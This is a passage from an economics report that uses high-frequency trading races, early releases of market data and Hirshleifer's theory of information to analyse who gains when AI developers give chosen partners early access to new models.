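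They found at least 15 fully licensed microwave networks on the route and estimated that each cost an average of $8 million to build. They estimated the total cost of the cable and the towers, including five years of running costs, at more than $500 million. One network would have been enough to carry the prices, but a trading firm gains little from a network slower than its rivals'.

In 2018 the network operator Zayo bought Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half of what the cable had reportedly cost. The owners had collected revenue for over seven years by then, so they did not necessarily lose money. Fierce Network's *Zayo gets New York-to-Chicago low-latency route with $127M Spread Networks deal* put the cable's expected revenue in late 2017 at $22.8 million a year.

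### Why all the profit goes into the race

Traders in the model spend the whole prize on speed because of three features, each of which may or may not be present when a developer staggers access to AI.

The prize varies with how often news makes the share's value jump, which firms can't change by spending more. If the share in the example jumped three times a minute instead of once, the half-spread would rise to 2.5 cents and the prize to 22.5 cents, enough to support 25 firms at the original cost of speed. Society gets only a slightly earlier price change from the firms' spending. Spending on a better AI model can also raise output, and then it isn't wasted even if every competitor does the same.

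Each race also has only one winner. A firm that comes second by a billionth of a second gets nothing, so firms always have a reason to buy slightly better equipment. Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders for a moment and fill them together, so that the race is no longer winner-take-all. Many uses of AI already aren't. When two hospitals use a gated model to find flaws in their own software, the slower one still ends up with safer systems.

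Finally, anyone who pays can enter. Spread Networks offered its fibre to financial firms generally, and any firm with enough money could try to build microwave towers. In practice, entry was harder than in the model. A technology manager at the trading firm Peak6, whom Themis also quotes, doubted that many companies could build their own microwave network and said Peak6 had decided to stay out.

If newcomers can't join the race, the firms already in it can keep some of the money as profit. Suppose the exchange in the example admitted only three firms, each spending the original 0.9 cents a minute on speed. Investors would still pay 9 cents a minute. The firms would spend 2.7 cents of that on speed and keep 6.3 cents as profit, or 2.1 cents each. Less money would be wasted on speed, but investors would be no better off, and the exchange could charge each firm up to 2.1 cents a minute for admission.

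OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 was closed in this way, because a firm could not become a partner just by paying. If partners used GPT-5.6 to win business from other firms, the arrangement did not force them to spend their gains on staying ahead. Firms might have spent money to get selected, for instance on lobbying, but the economic model does not cover that.

### Strong assumptions and falling trading costs

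In the model, the public signal gives the share's exact value, and a firm can always sell the share at that value without cost. Investors have no private information, and firms do not mind risk or holding shares. Budish and colleagues chose these assumptions to favour low trading costs. Without sniping, competition between market makers would push the spread to zero, so any spread that remains must come from sniping.

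The same choice limits what the model can show about real markets. Real market makers also trade against better-informed people and bear risk, and the spread has to cover those costs too. The model shows that sniping adds to the spread, but how much it adds has to be measured.

The effect of speed also depends on whether the firms or the exchange gets faster. In the model, firms race one another while the exchange's speed stays the same. When the exchange speeds up, a market maker can protect itself by updating its quotes sooner, but snipers can also reach those quotes sooner. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a finding by the economists Menkveld and Zoican that a faster exchange widens the spread only if news arrives often compared with investors. The same balance between jumps and investor trades sets the spread in the example.

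The most common objection is that trading became much cheaper during the decades when computers took over. Aldridge cites early research in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Budish and his co-authors reply that they claim only that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than before high-frequency trading. Spreads can fall and still be wider than necessary, because a computer can do a market maker's job for less than a person while still losing money to snipers. The right comparison is with a market that has the same computers but no sniping. Neither a chart of falling spreads nor the 2005–2011 data can provide that comparison, since the data cover the profits in one pair of securities and not the share of investors' costs that sniping accounts for.

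## What the trading-speed race costs and who wins it

To measure what sniping costs investors, researchers first have to find the races, but an exchange's usual trading record leaves out the firms that lost. Suppose a market maker's offer to sell at $10.01 becomes outdated and five firms rush to accept it. The record shows one purchase at $10.01, just as it would if only one investor had tried to buy.

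But the exchange also sends each of the four losers a message that its order failed. If the market maker tried to withdraw the offer too late, it gets one as well. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used these messages to see whole races, including the losers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The roughly 2.2 billion messages cover the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest listed British companies, for 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock at the edge of the exchange's network timed each one to the microsecond, a millionth of a second.

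### How to recognise a race

Aquilina and colleagues define a race as an event in which at least two participants send messages to trade against or withdraw offers in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book. The messages must arrive at almost the same time, and at least one must succeed and at least one must fail.

The time limit was short enough that the second firm could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and even the fastest firm needed another 29 microseconds to respond to a report. If two messages arrived 100 microseconds apart, the later one could not be a response to the earlier one, so both firms were probably acting on something they had already seen. The limit varied with the exchange's delay, averaging about 200 microseconds and never exceeding 500.

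Two messages could also arrive together by coincidence. In a typical FTSE 100 share (one of the 100 largest companies), messages that could be part of a race arrived slightly more than once a second. If they had arrived at random, two would have fallen within 200 microseconds of each other, on the same side of the book, once or twice a day. The study found 537 races a day.

### What the races cost

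That is about one race a minute for each FTSE 100 share. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. On an average day, all the races in a FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

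The average gain from a race was only about £2, or roughly half a tick per share (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). In 29% of races the winning side was losing money ten seconds later, so real signals are less reliable than the one in the economic model.

Aquilina and colleagues divided the total profit from races by the value of all other trading and got 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. An investor making that trade pays about $3.20 through the spread, measured from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Sniping accounts for about a sixth of this, so they estimate that eliminating it would cut the cost of liquidity (the ability to trade promptly at close to the current price) by 17%. They acknowledge that households can ignore 53 cents, but a fund that trades £1 billion pays £53,400.

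The paper also reports that price movements in races equal 33% of the spread, which makes sniping look twice as costly. That figure is higher because it leaves out the spread that snipers pay. In a typical FTSE 100 race, the price moves by about $5 for every $10,000 traded, but the sniper pays about $3 in spread, so the market maker loses only $2. The 17% figure counts that $2 loss rather than the whole $5, so it is the better guide to what investors would save.

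The estimate depends mostly on how far apart in time two messages can be and still count as one race. With a limit of 50 microseconds, the possible saving falls from 17% to 7%. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, it rises to 42%. Two firms that respond 5 microseconds apart almost certainly saw the same news at the same time. If they respond 3 milliseconds apart, the faster firm may have known something its rival did not yet know, which would make its profit look less like a rent. Requiring three participants instead of two also lowers the saving, to about 10%. Budish helped develop the theory of sniping, so it matters that he and his co-authors published these alternatives and conceded that a strict enough definition would bring the result close to zero.

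The estimated prize is about £60 million a year in British shares. Applying the London rate to share trading worldwide gives $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy, it gives between $6.5 billion and $7 billion. This assumes that other stock markets resemble London's, although American shares trade on many more exchanges. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. It may be too high in places, because some exchanges include their opening and closing auctions in the volumes they report.

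The $5 billion or so is the prize before firms pay for speed, and the London messages contain no information about those costs.

### Who wins

Six firms won 82% of the races, and in most races the loser was also one of the six. The firm with the most wins won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%. The firm with the second-most wins won 18% and lost 27%. Aquilina and colleagues note that this fits the theory, in which chance decides races between equally fast firms.

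The six did not all trade in the same way. The table gives each group's share of activity in FTSE 100 races.

| Group | Races won | Trading against other firms' quotes | Quotes that others traded against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fast firms that mainly snipe | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two fast firms that also make markets | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 18% | 21% | 58% |

The largest flow, about a third of the value traded in races, came from the four snipers trading against quotes from firms outside the top six. In the simplest version of the model, every market maker is as fast as the snipers, but in London much of the loss fell directly on slower participants.

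When their quotes were at stake in a race, the top six firms also tried to withdraw them more often, about 35% of the time compared with less than 8% for everyone else. But speed helped little once a sniper had reached a quote. The top six lost an average of 1.7 basis points on those trades, and the others lost 1.9.

### Whether speed causes the concentration

The fastest firms might also have the best forecasts, the most capital or the cheapest borrowing, so speed may not explain their success. The London data also cover only nine weeks, which is too short to tell whether the same firms keep winning.

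Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, in *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, came closer to separating the effect of speed from that of a firm's other advantages. Using Swedish trading data, they found that differences in relative latency, a firm's speed compared with its rivals, accounted for large differences in trading performance. Firms that moved up the speed ranking by upgrading their co-location then performed better. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between fast and slow firms, because a firm's forecasting skill or capital need not change when it installs a faster connection. It is not conclusive, since a firm may buy the upgrade as part of a wider expansion.

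On this account, profits depend on how firms rank by speed, so if every firm halved its delay, the distribution of profits would not change.

An earlier abstract of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* reported that a few firms had a high share of revenue and trading volume, that this share did not decline over five years, and that newcomers were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. The published abstract omits these findings, so they carry less weight than the result on rank. Concentration could also have stayed steady while one leading firm replaced another, although the newcomers' difficulties suggest that this was not common.

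Speed therefore looks necessary for winning races, but it produces a small group of leading firms rather than a single dominant one, and the members of that group beat one another largely by luck. The head of an American trading firm told one of the London study's authors that seven firms in the United States were on the "lead lap". These groups formed in markets where firms can buy fast connections from exchanges. If the rewards from an AI model also go mainly to whoever is slightly ahead, selling it to every customer might still leave most of the gains with a few.

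### Speed as protection

Market makers protected by a faster connection may be willing to offer investors better prices. Brogaard, Hagströmer, Nordén and Riordan tested this in *Trading Fast and Slow* (2015), which studied an optional faster co-location service at the Stockholm exchange. The buyers were mainly market makers, who used the extra speed to avoid losses on outdated quotes and hold more shares. Trading conditions improved across the market, including for participants without co-location. Baron and colleagues likewise found that speed helped with market making as well as arbitrage, and that part of the benefit came from better risk control.

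Fast traders can also make prices more accurate. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that these firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors on the American exchange Nasdaq. They did this mainly with orders that traded against other people's quotes, the type that snipers use. Banning such orders would therefore slow price discovery as well as sniping.

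How much investors gain from this depends on how quickly the price would have changed anyway. In London, the race winner's average gain in FTSE 100 shares grew from 0.08 ticks after one millisecond to 0.48 ticks after ten seconds, so prices took time to absorb whatever had set off the race. The trades that began this adjustment may have been useful, but without the winner, the next firm would usually have made the same trade a few microseconds later.

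Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the long fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors. The fall is therefore not good evidence in favor of the latest stage of the race either.

### What happened when it rained

The Stockholm upgrade made some firms faster, while bad weather between Chicago and New York slowed the fastest ones. Heavy rain and snow disrupt microwave signals but not underground cables, so whenever the weather interrupted the private microwave networks in 2011 and 2012, the fastest traders lost their lead over firms that used the cable. These interruptions were a natural experiment because traders didn't choose when they happened.

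*Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) compares trading during these storms with trading at other times. When the microwave networks failed, market makers lost less to better-informed or faster traders, and trading became cheaper. Everyone still had computers and a fast cable, so the improvement came from removing differences in speed rather than a return to slow trading.

The second half of the study does not rely on the weather, which helps address the concern that storms might affect markets in other ways, such as by keeping traders at home. The differences in speed later disappeared for good, once firms without their own networks could buy microwave access. Shkilko and Sokolov found similar effects on trading costs, and larger gains from trade, meaning the benefit buyers and sellers get from dealing with each other.

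Trading costs fell both when rain slowed the fastest firms to the speed of the cable and when the sale of microwave access let other firms match the fastest. For AI access, this suggests that where a head start is harmful, a developer may be able to remove the harm by admitting the remaining customers sooner, without withdrawing the model from those who already have it.

Theorists had expected both the rain study's result and the Stockholm study's, though the two seem to disagree. Shkilko and Sokolov list four theoretical papers in which speed differences can improve a market and several in which they can damage it. The effect depends largely on who becomes faster. In Stockholm, the firms that bought extra speed were mainly market makers protecting their quotes. The firms that lost their speed advantage in the storms had been using it, at least partly, to trade against other people's quotes.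 The London figures resemble the storm case, since four of the six leading firms traded against others' quotes about five times as much as others traded against theirs.

### A dispute over three nanoseconds

Since the London data were collected, some firms have begun competing over nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. A dispute at Eurex, the large German derivatives exchange, shows how they do it. According to *Insights into trading system dynamics*, a presentation by Eurex's owner, Deutsche Börse, some of the exchange's network switches start forwarding a message before all of it has arrived, so the first bytes to reach the switch reserve a place in the queue.

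A trader can exploit this by starting to send an order before it knows whether it wants to trade. If the expected news arrives, it completes the order; otherwise it abandons the message. Traders call this speculative triggering. In July 2020 Eurex set up a network address where firms could send their abandoned messages so that these would not burden the trading system.

Mosaic Finance, a small Paris trading firm, accused some rivals of gaining 3.2 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel a metre, by sending Eurex millions of malformed message fragments. Eurex allowed 30,000 frames, or complete network messages, per second on each connection, but Mosaic said the exchange's equipment did not count the fragments as frames. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, a trade-press report from 2025, describes the allegation.

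Mosaic tried the technique itself over ten trading sessions in April and May 2024. The rate at which it arrived first in the market for futures on the DAX, Germany's main share index, rose from 7% to 28%. It estimated that without the technique it was losing €75 million a year in revenue. Mosaic ran the test to support its own case, and the revenue figure extrapolates from one market to all of its strategies. If the hit rates are roughly right, a lead of about three nanoseconds quadrupled Mosaic's wins in a winner-take-all race.

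Eurex denied any abuse. It said it permitted speculative triggering within its rules, all participants faced the same requirements, and the activity was a small share of trading. In December 2024 a court in Wiesbaden rejected Mosaic's attempt to make the regional supervisor intervene, ruling that the supervisor acts for the public, not individual firms. The court did not rule on whether the technique was allowed. Mosaic then complained to the European Union's securities regulator.

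On 8 December 2025, a year after the ruling, Eurex (2025) announced that its limits would cover such fragments from 20 April 2026. Eurex said in the notice that it had allowed customised signal patterns as a way to reduce latency and had not yet set specific limits for them. This supports the part of Mosaic's complaint that said the old cap left a gap, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* thought the change would end the practice. Eurex called the change a clarification and said it was not prohibiting speculative triggering.

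In January and February 2026 Global Trading reported that the New York Stock Exchange had taken a stricter position than Eurex, and that the Hong Kong exchange and Cboe, an American exchange operator, had clarified that they banned the corrupted form. In March the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended Cboe's rule after a group representing trading firms opposed it. *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe's New Disruptive Trading Rule*, a note by the law firm Katten, explains that Cboe had used a procedure that skips public comment and is meant for uncontroversial rules, although the rule placed a wide range of new duties on traders.

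Firms also still compete over where to put their antennas. The London exchange group moved its main data centre in 2023 and installed a radio on the roof to carry orders to and from rival markets. Bloomberg's *High Frequency Trading Triggers a Showdown Over a London Rooftop* (October 2025) described the building as the site of one of the fiercest battles in high-frequency trading.

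## What happened when a few traders got the news first

A developer that previews a model for chosen partners decides who gets it first. Two American episodes are closer to this than the races on stock exchanges, where every firm could see the news at the same moment and the fastest one won. In the first, a news company sold a market-moving survey result to a few clients two seconds before its other subscribers got it. In the second, a government contractor sent company filings to about forty paying subscribers seconds or minutes before the public could read them, and hardly anyone outside the group knew about the early access.

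### Two seconds with a consumer survey

The University of Michigan surveys American households by telephone and publishes an index of consumer sentiment twice a month. A surprising figure can move the whole stock market. From 2007 the news company Thomson Reuters paid the university at least $1 million a year for the exclusive right to distribute the index. According to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters suspends early release of key data* (2013), about a dozen clients got the figure at 9:54:58 in the morning, other Thomson Reuters clients at 9:55 and the public at 10:00. The news spread widely from 9:55, because services such as Bloomberg reported it at once. The dozen early clients each paid more than $6,000 a month and got the number in a format that trading programs could read.

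*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examines trading in S&P 500 futures on 54 release days between January 2009 and June 2013. In the second that began at 9:54:58, an average of 2,855 contracts changed hands, compared with 87 in an ordinary second. The price fell by 10.4 basis points in that second when the news was bad and rose by 6.9 when it was good. The first 200 milliseconds accounted for 89% of the fall and 85% of the rise. The price did not drift significantly in the ten seconds after 9:55, so anyone who traded then got a price that already reflected the survey.

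### Separating the early release from everything else

Prices might have adjusted that fast anyway, since computers trade on much scheduled news that nobody receives early. To isolate the effect of the two-second head start, Hu and colleagues used a difference-in-difference design, which compares how one group changed when a practice ended with how a similar group that never had the practice changed over the same period. Thomson Reuters stopped the early release in July 2013. The comparison group was the non-manufacturing index of the Institute for Supply Management (ISM), another closely watched survey, which all traders received at the same time throughout.

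If the two-second head start made no difference, the market's reaction to both indices should have changed by about the same amount after July 2013. Hu and colleagues measured how far futures prices kept moving in the direction of the news after the first second, a sign that prices had not yet absorbed the news. The table shows this movement over the next four seconds, in basis points, for a surprise of typical size (one standard deviation).

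| Index | January 2009 to June 2013 | July 2013 to June 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (early release until July 2013) | −0.44 | 0.87 | +1.31 |
| ISM non-manufacturing (never released early) | 3.07 | 1.19 | −1.88 |

The two changes differ by 3.19 basis points, which is the estimated effect of the early release. This is large compared with the Michigan index's effect on the price in the first second, which was 8.26 basis points. A second comparison, using the ISM's manufacturing index, gave a similar estimate of 2.83 basis points.

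The ISM index seems a reasonable comparison for the Michigan index, because the market's first-second reactions to the two were nearly equal both before and after July 2013. But Hu and colleagues suspect that the suspension discouraged fast trading on other indices too. If it did, the comparison group was also affected, and the 3.19 figure is less reliable than the design suggests. The direction of the effect is more certain, since the Michigan figures show it even without the comparison.

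Prices also settled sooner under the early release. In the first second, price swings were about six times their normal size for both indices. Over the next four seconds, they were 2.6 times normal for the Michigan index and 3.9 times for the ISM index. After the early release ended, the two figures were nearly equal, at 2.2 and 2.5. Anyone who has to trade while prices are swinging risks getting a bad price, so it helps more people than just the dozen clients when prices settle sooner.

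### Why an early release might help outsiders

Hu and colleagues conclude that the early release reduced the fast traders' advantage over everyone else. A client who got the number at 9:54:58 knew that about eleven rivals had it too and could read it just as easily. A client who waited even a fraction of a second would trade at a price the others had already moved, so the clients traded against one another until the price reflected the news. When everyone gets the figure at 9:55, the fastest firms still act on it first, but they trade against slower investors who came to the market for the same news.

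This argument holds only if outsiders don't trade during the two seconds, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the arrangement was fully public. It was only partly public, because Thomson Reuters advertised it to fast traders but most other people learned of it from the press in June 2013.

Many investors stayed out of the market regardless. The order book held 11,417 contracts at the five best prices on each side at 9:50, but only 3,912 by 9:54:57. The book was about as thin just before ISM releases, which no group of traders received early, so investors were probably avoiding the scheduled announcement itself, whether or not they knew a dozen firms would see it early.

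Some outdated offers did remain in the book, and Hu and colleagues estimate that the early clients together could have made at most $21,208 from them at a typical release. A dozen clients paying $6,000 each spent about $72,000 a month, so they must have expected to profit in other ways. They could have traded in other markets or against orders that arrived during the two seconds, which the estimate leaves out.

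### Who lost during the two seconds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, examined 118 individual American shares on 40 release days from January 2008 to August 2009, using Nasdaq records that label 26 firms as high-frequency traders. Assuming that a firm that traded against someone's quote at 9:54:58 closed its position a few seconds later, they calculated that the 26 firms made up to $41,637 in total. The trades the firms opened one second later made only $6,362, which is consistent with the futures data, where the advantage was also mostly gone after a second.

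Wu and colleagues scale this up to more than 7,000 shares and estimate a profit of about $2.5 million. The scaling probably overstates the profit from shares, because nearly all of the sample's profit came from its 40 large companies, and large companies make up a much smaller part of the whole market. Wu and colleagues still consider their estimate conservative, because some of the 26 firms may not have had early access and may have traded in the wrong direction, and because the figure excludes futures and funds.

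Firms and investors whose quotes were standing in the order book lost about $78,000, of which $33,356 fell on the 26 fast firms and $44,659 on everyone else. The total exceeds the fast firms' gain because other traders also profited by trading against old quotes. This split fits poorly with the idea that the early clients traded mostly among themselves, but it is uncertain because Nasdaq's label misses some fast firms, including those inside large brokers.

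Wu and colleagues treat these profits as a cost to other market participants, while Hu and colleagues present the early release as helping them. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Hu and colleagues ask whether someone who trades after 9:55 gets a fair price, and Wu and colleagues ask who made and lost money in the two seconds before. A price can become accurate quickly because traders with the news trade against old quotes, and whoever posted those quotes loses money.

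Neither paper shows what slower market makers would have lost if everyone had got the figure at 9:55. The London data on trading races show that fast firms also pick off outdated quotes when nobody has early access. Slower firms would probably have lost some of the $44,659 anyway, so that amount probably overstates the harm done by the early release. Estimating the harm would require comparing such losses before and after July 2013, but the Nasdaq records stop in 2009.

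### Company filings that arrived early by accident

Listed American companies must report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the reports on its EDGAR website. In 2014 a contractor also sent the reports to about forty subscribers, who each paid roughly $15,000 a year. The subscribers and the website were supposed to get each filing at the same time, but the website often got it later. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* (Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, 2014) recorded the delays from 25 June to 15 October 2014, before the public knew about them.

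The median delay across 42,619 filings by listed companies was 26 seconds. A quarter of the filings took almost three minutes or longer to reach the website, and a tenth took almost eight minutes or longer. Nobody traded during most of these delays, because the share rarely traded or the delay was too short. The main results come from the about 2,500 filings with at least one trade before the public release.

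The length of a delay had almost nothing to do with the company or the content of the filing. Delays were longer at busy times, especially just after the market closed at 4 pm, but were otherwise close to random. Subscribers therefore saw some filings a few seconds before everyone else and others several minutes before, largely by chance, which made the episode close to an experiment.

Each additional 100 seconds of early access was worth 6 to 9 basis points to subscribers, or $600 to $900 on a $1 million position. For filings that moved the share price by more than 2% by the next day's close, it was worth about 25 basis points. These are potential profits, calculated by using the later price to determine whether a subscriber should have bought or sold. Subscribers had to judge that from the filing alone.

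Trading jumped to about ten times its normal rate in the first second after subscribers got a filing. Prices then barely moved for about 100 seconds, and took five to six minutes to reflect half of the news. A program can compare a consumer sentiment figure with a forecast, but a report of a merger or a lost contract needs interpretation. Software can now read such a report much faster than in 2014, so prices would probably adjust sooner today.

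Subscribers also seem to have traded more slowly when they had more time. Around nine in the morning, they could expect a delay of about 40 seconds and had to hurry, while just after the close they could expect more than four minutes and could buy in small amounts. Bolandnazar, Jackson and colleagues (2020) found in *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information*, the published version of the research, that when the expected delay was longer, subscribers traded less intensively and prices absorbed the news more slowly.

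### Overreacting to old news

The delays also harmed some investors who traded after the public release. Suppose a share trades at $10.00 and a filing contains good news worth 10 cents a share. Subscribers buy for several minutes and push the price to $10.05. The filing then appears on the website, and other investors, who think the information is new, push the price to $10.12. Over the next few days the price settles back to $10.10. Investors who bought at $10.12 overpaid by two cents a share, and a subscriber who sold at that price profited from their mistake.

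Jackson and colleagues found this pattern when the delay was longer than 100 seconds. Between 22% and 31% of the price movement after the public release reversed over the following days, depending on how they measured it. Prices did not reverse after shorter delays, as one would expect if subscribers had not yet moved them much. The evidence is not especially strong, because some of the estimates are only marginally significant on their own and the reversal appeared only after good news.

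Jackson and colleagues attribute the overreaction to the public's ignorance of the early release, which they think did more damage than it would have if people had known about it. That is plausible, because investors who knew that others had been trading on a filing for five minutes would have allowed for it. The data don't allow a direct test, because the delays shrank sharply once the press reported them and so were never both long and widely known.

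### Four conditions that separate the cases

The two cases differ in four ways that help explain why one looks nearly harmless and the other does not. Anyone assessing an early release, including a preview of an AI model, can check the same conditions.

| Condition | Michigan index | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders know about the head start? | Fast traders did; most others learned of it in June 2013 | No, until October 2014 |
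| How long was it? | Two seconds | Random, with a median of 26 seconds and often several minutes |
| How many had it? | About a dozen clients | About forty subscribers, plus anyone who watched the SEC's file server |
| Could outsiders stay out of the market meanwhile? | Yes, because everyone knew the release schedule | Rarely, because about 95% of the filings with trades were unscheduled |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the delay's length, because in the filings case the length varied by chance while the other conditions stayed the same. Long delays gave subscribers larger opportunities and led to overreaction, while short delays had little of either effect.

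Being able to stay out of the market limits the damage even when outsiders know little. Investors could avoid trading for a few minutes on two Fridays a month without losing much, and many did so before the Michigan release without necessarily knowing about the early tier. But they can't avoid every share all day in case a company files a report.

Outsiders who know about the head start can allow for it in the prices they accept, and some can try to get the same access. After the press revealed the filing delays, Jackson and colleagues often found the SEC's file server, another source of early copies, at its limit of 50 users. They had never found it full before, so other traders had probably begun to use it.

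Prices took minutes to adjust when forty subscribers had the news early, but milliseconds when a dozen did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if competition among people with early access protects outsiders. The number of people with access probably matters most when few people have it. In a well-known model by the economist Albert Kyle, a single informed trader spreads purchases evenly over the whole period because nobody else will move the price first. With several informed traders, the speed also depends on how easily they can all tell what the news means. Traders race to act on a number that everyone interprets identically, but a long document may leave them with different opinions and less reason to rush.

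Apart from length, these conditions come from comparing only two cases, which differ in everything at once, including the type of news. They are more useful as a checklist than as a formula for predicting how much harm to expect.

### Why both arrangements ended

Neither arrangement ended because someone had measured its effect on prices. According to Finextra's *Thomson Reuters suspends early peeks at consumer data for HFT clients*, a former Thomson Reuters employee's whistleblower complaint led New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to investigate. CBS News reported that his office was looking at whether preferential disclosure was a fair business practice. In July 2013, Thomson Reuters agreed to suspend the early release while the investigation continued.

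The suspension removed only one tier of early access. Marketplace's *Reuters ends early access to consumer data* pointed out that all Thomson Reuters clients still got the figure five minutes before its official publication. The university then moved distribution to Bloomberg, which from January 2015 released the index to everyone at 10:00. Poynter's *Bloomberg deal ends early looks at market-moving consumer survey data* (2014) reported that the ban on early access would last at least five years.

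The case for letting the practice continue was that the university had produced the survey with private money, American law placed few limits on how private organisations release their own data, and any firm could buy early access. The university's spokesman also said the arrangement complied with the rules. Wu and colleagues reply that the option to buy access does not benefit all investors equally, because two seconds are worth a lot to a firm with fast computers and nothing to a pension fund. They also warn that investors who think others are preying on them may trade less or leave the market.

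New York Attorney General Schneiderman made a similar argument about confidence in a 2014 statement on the Bloomberg deal, calling "one set of rules for the entire market" critical to restoring it. Showing that prices adjust three basis points faster does not address that argument. Hu and colleagues argue that fair-disclosure rules give too much weight to simple fairness and too little to economic effects, but they accept that faster price discovery does not prove that the market as a whole works better.

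The filings case was easier to decide, because nobody had intended the head start and the SEC had said that subscribers and the public got filings at the same time. The Wall Street Journal revealed the delays on 30 October 2014, and the leaders of the Senate banking committee demanded that the SEC end them. In December, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, promised that filings would reach the public website before paying subscribers.

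Nobody could also have given regulators a reliable estimate of the effect of the two-second head start in July 2013, because the difference-in-difference design needed data from a period without it. Hu and colleagues wrote a first draft soon after the suspension, but had too few later releases for a robust result. Their published estimate uses data up to June 2016, almost three years after Thomson Reuters had given in.

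## What makes a head start last

Subscribers who got company filings early profited from news that everyone would soon be able to read. A firm that gets an AI model early can do the same, but it can also find things that nobody would otherwise have known. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will learn anyway (such as tomorrow's weather), from discovery, which is finding out something that would stay hidden if nobody looked for it (such as the melting point of a new alloy).

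Hirshleifer used a corn example to show that foreknowledge can enrich one person without making society any richer. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the year is good, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn that pay out in only one of the two cases. A good-year claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a bad-year claim costs 0.5. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell claims to their 80 bad-year units for 40 units of today's corn, then use those to buy claims to 133 good-year units. They will have 333 units next year instead of 200. The extra 133 come from the people they traded with, since the harvest is no larger.

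If everyone had learned the news at once, prices would have changed immediately and everyone would have kept their 200 units. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay a lot to be the only one with it.

A secret forecast can fail to improve what people plant, even when they are free to choose a different crop. Suppose each person can plant one of two crops: one yields 25 units, but only in a good year, and the other yields 24, but only in a bad year. At the prices set before any news, the bad-year crop is worth more (24 × 0.5 = 12, against 25 × 0.3 = 7.5), so everyone plants it. Someone who secretly knows that a good year is coming plants it too, and sells the crop in advance to people who don't know it will be worthless. Everyone plants the right crop only if the news is public. This result depends on the informed person being able to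 sell in advance at a price that doesn't reflect the news. A hospital that finds a flaw in its own software has no such buyer, so it will repair the flaw.

A discovery can also bring its owner profits that depend little on its usefulness. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to charge people for using it. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could have bought land suited to cotton before its price rose. Cheaper cotton was a gain to society, while a profit on the land would only have moved wealth from the sellers to Whitney. The profit need not be related to the gain, since a small improvement can cause large changes in prices. Similarly, an AI developer that knows its next model will replace some type of software also knows whose shares are likely to fall.

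### Four uses of an early model

When a bank uses early access to a model to interpret a company's published results faster than its rivals, it knows in advance about a price change that would soon happen anyway. Society benefits, at most, from the price adjusting slightly sooner.

Winning a contract is partly a transfer too. If the model only helps a firm write a more persuasive bid, the winner gains what the loser loses. If it lets the winner do the work for $700,000 when the next-best firm would have needed $800,000, society saves $100,000, however the winner and the client divide it.

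A new drug is a discovery, but the reward for finding it first can be far larger than the benefit of having it sooner. Suppose a firm with a ten-week head start finds a drug that a rival would have found ten weeks later with the same model. Patients get the drug ten weeks sooner. The firm gets a patent, which normally lasts twenty years from filing, and the rival gets nothing. The race for a patent is winner-take-all, like the race to trade on an outdated quote, though it leaves patients with a new drug.

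Private and public gains are closest when a head start is used to fix code. A software flaw stays hidden until someone looks for it, and a repair is useful even if every competitor makes the same one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The model's early partners had been using it to find and fix flaws, though the timing doesn't prove that it found all of these.

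### Adding up the gain

A firm's gain from a head start can be written as

G = v × T × s + R.

Here v is the value the early model adds each week, T is the length of the head start in weeks, and s is the share of that value that other early users don't compete away. R is any value that continues after general release. In the model of trading races, firms spend the whole prize on speed, so s is zero.

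Suppose a software contractor gets a model six weeks early and saves $50,000 a week in labour (all numbers here are invented). Some of its rivals also have the model, and they undercut one another until the contractor keeps 40% of the saving and its clients get the rest through lower prices. The contractor gains $50,000 × 6 × 0.4 = $120,000. At general release, its other rivals get the same saving, prices fall further, and R is zero.

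Now suppose that during those six weeks the contractor also signs 20 clients who would otherwise have gone to its rivals. Together they bring in $40,000 of profit in the first month after general release. If A is that first month's profit and g is the fraction of it that remains one month later, then, ignoring interest,

R = A / (1 − g) when g is less than 1.

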